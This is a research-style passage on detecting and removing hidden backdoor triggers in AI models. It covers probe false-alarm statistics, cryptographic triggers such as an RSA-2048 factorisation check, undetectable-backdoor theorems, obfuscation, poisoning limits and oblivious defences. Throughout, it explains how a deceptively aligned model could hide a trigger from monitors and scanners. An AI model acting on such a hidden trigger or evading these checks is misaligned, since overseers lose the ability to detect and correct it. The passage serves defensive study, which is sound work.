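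Real scores can fall off even faster. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect false reports by AI agents, using transcripts replayed through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an ROC-AUC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 transcripts with false claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The benchmark's transcripts averaged 16 turns, so even a 1% rate per turn could mean a false alarm on about 15% of harmless transcripts. The probe used GLM's activations, not Gemini's, so the experiment measures how well it recognised false reports in a transcript, not whether it could detect the intentions of the model that wrote the transcript.

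Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in a million also takes millions of clean inputs. By the 3/n bound, a developer needs to run three million independent clean inputs without a flag to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a million. A detector whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time. To estimate the rate to within about 30%, the developer would need around ten million inputs, which would produce about ten false alarms.

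Those inputs must also be free of the trigger. If the developer takes three million inputs from ordinary traffic and one in a million meets the trigger, about three of them will be triggered. Someone must therefore investigate every flag, because an apparent false alarm may be a real triggered input.

It is cheaper to use the probe as a filter and send only the inputs it flags to a slower, more accurate check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* notes that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, and that putting probes in front of larger classifiers can cut costs by more than a factor of ten. If the probe flags 0.1% of clean inputs and the slower check wrongly confirms 0.1% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is one in a million. The developer has to measure the slower check's false-alarm rate on clean inputs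 that the probe has flagged, because the same inputs may confuse both.

### Using the score to estimate a probability

The same filter can help to estimate how often the model misbehaves:

P(bad output) = P(flag) × P(bad output | flag) + P(no flag) × P(bad output | no flag).

If ten of ten million inputs are triggered, the detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms would flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 clean inputs. If the model always misbehaves on a triggered input, experts who read only the flagged outputs, about a thousandth of the total, would find about ten bad ones. That gives an estimate of ten in ten million, or 10⁻⁶.

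This estimate leaves out any bad outputs the detector missed. If the experts also read 10,000 random unflagged outputs and found nothing wrong, the rate of bad outputs among unflagged inputs could still be 0.03%, or 300 times the estimate. The flagged outputs therefore show that the probability is at least about 10⁻⁶, but they do little to limit how high it could be.

A splitting method could also use the score to set the thresholds for its levels, but only if the score rises gradually rather than staying flat until the trigger is complete.

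### Thresholds set on ordinary inputs

A developer can use ordinary inputs to set the detector's false-alarm rate, but not to estimate how many triggered prompts it will catch. For the country backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, triggered prompts mostly scored lower than clean ones, so a threshold that flagged 1% of the clean prompts might have caught less than 1% of the triggered ones.

As with scans before deployment, the detection rate measured on planted backdoors may be higher than the rate for natural triggers. Suppose a detector catches 99% of planted cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a natural trigger raises the score by half as much as a planted one, and the scores are Gaussian, the detector catches only 35% of natural cases at the same threshold. For a detector that catches 99% of planted cases with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the rate for natural cases would be 11%.

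The threshold can also become outdated when the inputs change. In the example with two activations, an article from the 2030s has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.6. By 2033 most inputs would resemble this article, and a detector with a threshold of 5.3 would not flag them, even though the model would misbehave on nearly all of them. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag most of the traffic, but the developer might attribute this to ordinary changes in the news and recalculate the mean and covariance from current inputs. The detector would then treat triggered inputs as normal.

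## Triggers that cannot be found or estimated efficiently

A developer might eventually catch the 2032 model, because a fake article with enough randomised details could meet its condition. Some triggers are practically impossible for a tester to set off, because their conditions are easy to check but very hard to meet.

Hash functions such as SHA-256 provide simple examples. Computing an input's hash is fast, but the only known way to find an input whose hash starts with k zero bits is trial and error. If a model misbehaves only on such inputs, a tester needs about 2ᵏ attempts to find one. That is about a million attempts for k = 20, which takes seconds, but about 10³⁰ for k = 100.

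Paul Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A model could behave well until its input contains those primes, which it can check with a single multiplication. Finding the primes is much harder. The largest number of this kind factored so far has 829 bits, and factoring it took about 2,700 years of processor-core time. RSA-2048 has 2,048 bits, and the same method would need roughly a hundred billion times as much computation. Someone may eventually factor it with better algorithms or hardware, and the model would then misbehave when given the primes.

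### A correct estimate that gives no warning

Suppose a tester suspects this exact trigger and builds an input distribution in which every prompt contains RSA-2048 and a random 1,024-bit number presented as a factor of RSA-2048. If both true factors have 1,024 bits, the chance that a prompt contains one of them is 2/2¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Sampling only primes would raise this about 700-fold, which makes no practical difference.

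If the model also misbehaves by accident on one input in a trillion, the correct estimate is 10⁻¹² with or without the trigger, to about 300 decimal places. For the 2032 model, a wider distribution could make the trigger probable enough to distinguish from accidents. That doesn't work here, because nobody can build a distribution that gives the right factors a reasonable probability without knowing them or being able to compute them.

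The Alignment Research Center hopes that a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, which would make its probability of catastrophe noticeably higher than a benign model's. A model may well make such mistakes if it relies on many vague clues, but it would almost never make one if it checks a multiplication by running code. A network that multiplied inside its own layers might occasionally accept a wrong answer.

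A developer who could read the trigger condition in the weights wouldn't need to estimate its probability. They could change the weights so that the model's check for the condition always passed, then see what the model did. But a harmless model may also contain a circuit that produces bad behaviour when altered, such as one that predicts what a hostile opponent would do. The check could also be too well hidden in the weights for anyone to find.

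### Why no general estimator is expected

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can efficiently check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-hard to decide whether a 3-SAT formula has a satisfying assignment, which is a setting of its variables that makes the formula true.

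Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when its input satisfies a certain Boolean formula with 100 variables. On uniformly random inputs, the probability of misbehaviour is zero if no input satisfies the formula, and at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) otherwise. An estimator that was always within a factor of two would have to return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the formula can be satisfied. Since a network can compute any such formula, an efficient estimator this accurate for every network would solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

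The barrier applies when an estimate's error must be small relative to the true probability. Ten thousand random samples are usually enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 for any formula, however complicated. NP-hardness therefore doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimates to be as accurate as sampling. It also doesn't rule out estimates that are right on average over a family of formulas, like the 3-SAT estimates described earlier.

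In the Center's earlier example, a function is equally likely to have one bad input or none. With N possible inputs, the true probability of a bad output is either 0 or 1/N. When we can't compute an accurate estimate, the reasonable estimate is 1/(2N).

This estimate is correct on average over many such functions, though it is wrong for each one. Its average squared error is 1/(4N²), half that of always answering zero. Running a thousand of these functions on N random inputs each should produce about 500 bad outputs, which matches the estimate.

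But 1/(2N) is the product of a degree of belief, ½, and a frequency, 1/N. If N is 2¹⁰⁰, the product is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, which looks negligible and obscures the ½. The developer needs to know the ½ because an attacker who knows the bad input can supply it directly, so there is a 50% chance that such an attacker can make the function fail on demand.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can detect

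*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can put a developer in this position. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

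Their first theorem covers a bank that can only run the classifier and look at its outputs. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier from any training procedure. The trigger is a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, no efficient search will find even one input on which the classifier differs from the clean version, and seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone alter a new one.

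Someone who read the weights still couldn't find a triggering input, but they might notice the part of the network that verifies signatures. The second theorem rules this out for a narrower kind of model, networks with one hidden layer trained using random Fourier features. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. The company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different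 assumption.

The second theorem implies that an efficient estimator that reads the weights must give practically the same results for the clean and backdoored networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Those results could still be accurate, because triggered inputs have almost no probability under the ordinary distribution. The bank would then know the correct failure rate on ordinary applications but would learn nothing about what the key holder could do.

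The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Practical scanners can still find many ordinary backdoors. The theorem rules out an efficient scanner that works on every backdoor an attacker could plant.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A detector that runs alongside the model has one advantage over a scanner, which is that it sees the triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps by defining a game between an attacker and a defender:

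1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f, whose outputs are 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to work out which.

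The defender has a complete description of the function, but can still win half the time by guessing.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and present either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version, so nothing would distinguish a backdoored function from a clean one.

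How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in the class returns 1 on two different inputs. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of parameters.

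Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computation can win with probability

1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε,

apart from bounds on the constant, and never less than ½. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Suppose the VC dimension is a billion and the backdoor changes one output in a trillion. The constants in their proof sketch then give the defender at most about a 1.5% chance of losing.

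The defender wins by learning new functions, each from a set of samples of the suspect function's outputs, and taking a majority vote among them. The defender flags the input in question if the vote disagrees with the suspect function on it. This works because most sets contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the new functions tend to match f. In the numerical example, each set would need about 200 billion samples, and at least 80% of such sets would contain no differing input.

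This strategy may not work on a deceptively aligned model, whose trigger is not random. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that training new models could reproduce the problem that made the first one deceptive. The new models might then all agree on the bad output.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time defence exists for every class that is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, as long as ε is small enough. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, can produce a close approximation of that function with high probability.

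A defence can sometimes be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, then returns the output stored at the leaf the input reaches. To treat only a few inputs differently, the tree needs many tests to single them out, so those inputs reach deep leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more tests deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches such a leaf, which takes one run of the tree and no samples.

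Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its output. Such defences can fail if they examine only small parts of the computation. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one eighth of the time, so a detector that checked each gate for rare combinations would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare condition visible, but a defender needs to know which rewriting to try.

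### Obfuscation

An efficient defence may be impossible for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden. Christiano and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that are about as expressive as neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

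Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits, even when given the entire circuit and the input that would trigger the backdoor. Because the clean and backdoored circuits differ only on that input, ε is small enough that a defender with unlimited computation would almost certainly win from the same information.

This rules out a general guarantee for the activation-based detectors described earlier, even with perfect access to the model. It doesn't show how those detectors will perform on a network that nobody has obfuscated.

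### Whether ordinary training produces such triggers

These theorems concern the worst case, which ordinary training may never produce. The Alignment Research Center thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the proof. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute.

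*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal version of this reply for triggers planted through poisoned data. The theorem assumes that information about the trigger condition reaches the model only through labels that mark each training example as triggered or not. If the model can learn the condition from those labels, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. So poisoning cannot efficiently plant a condition that no efficient learner could reconstruct.

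Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions that each depended on a secret key. For the easier condition, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct it rose together, but both stayed at chance for the condition based on a hard cryptographic problem. Backdoors from earlier research, triggered by features such as sentence structure or writing style, showed the same pattern.

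This is good evidence against one kind of hidden trigger, but the defence requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, so a developer who has never seen one can't use it. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide such examples and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues.

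The reply is weakest for the RSA-2048 trigger in a deceptively aligned model, because such a model would not have to learn the check from labelled examples. If it could already multiply or run code, it would need only a plan to wait for the factors. Neither the theorem nor the experiments address whether training would produce a model with such a plan.

### Watching the training

Someone who observes training may learn things that are hard to find in the finished weights. In the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. The explanation that ARC wants to build during training could help a defender in a similar way. If a network learned to check factorisations and to behave differently when the check passed, the defender might be able to see this from the explanation, even though the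 trigger's probability was practically zero.

This assumes that someone trustworthy observes the whole process, so it doesn't help a person who downloads a finished model. It also requires an algorithm for updating the explanation, which ARC still lacks. Nobody has tested the idea on a hidden trigger in a trained language model.

Watching the training may also not be enough if the trainer is dishonest. In the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals the training data and all the random numbers, because the tampered numbers look random too. The client would have to supply those numbers or make sure they came from a trustworthy source. The client could also require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. This is also much harder to arrange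 if the client is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as for computing power.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. These defences rely on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s in which a program answers one question by answering several random ones.

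Suppose a model should multiply its input x by a fixed secret number and give the remainder after dividing by n. Its output f(x) is wrong on one input in a million, and an attacker chose which ones. Instead of asking for f(x), the user picks a random number u and calculates

f(x + u) − f(u),

with all arithmetic done on remainders. If both outputs are right, the difference is the right answer for x. Each question, taken alone, is completely random, so it has only a one in a million chance of being one of the bad inputs. The final answer is therefore wrong at most about twice in a million attempts, even if x itself is a trigger. Nobody had to find the trigger or even know whether there was one.

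Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models that learn from noisy data. They can replace the whole model with a clean one if the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input bits. If the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, they can clean up the answer to one input at a time. Their methods require only the ability to run the suspect model, with no assumptions about how its maker might have hidden a backdoor.

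Goldwasser and colleagues make strong assumptions about the task. The correct output must be connected by a mathematical rule to the outputs on random inputs. Nobody knows such a rule for writing software or answering general questions, so the method doesn't yet apply to a language model's usual work. The paper consists of proofs rather than experiments on trained models, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

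A simpler method, also analysed in the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. It assumes that similar inputs usually have similar correct outputs, and that the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. Noise would disable an exact RSA-2048 check, because changing one digit of a factor changes the product. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to defeat that trigger could make the model useless.

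Ordinary safety training can also remove a trigger that nobody has found. In *Sleeper Agents*, it was highly effective at removing backdoors from small models, but backdoors in larger models survived. The team knew the triggers, so they could test them after training. A developer who applied the same training to a model with an unknown RSA-2048 trigger would get clean test results whether or not the training had removed the trigger.
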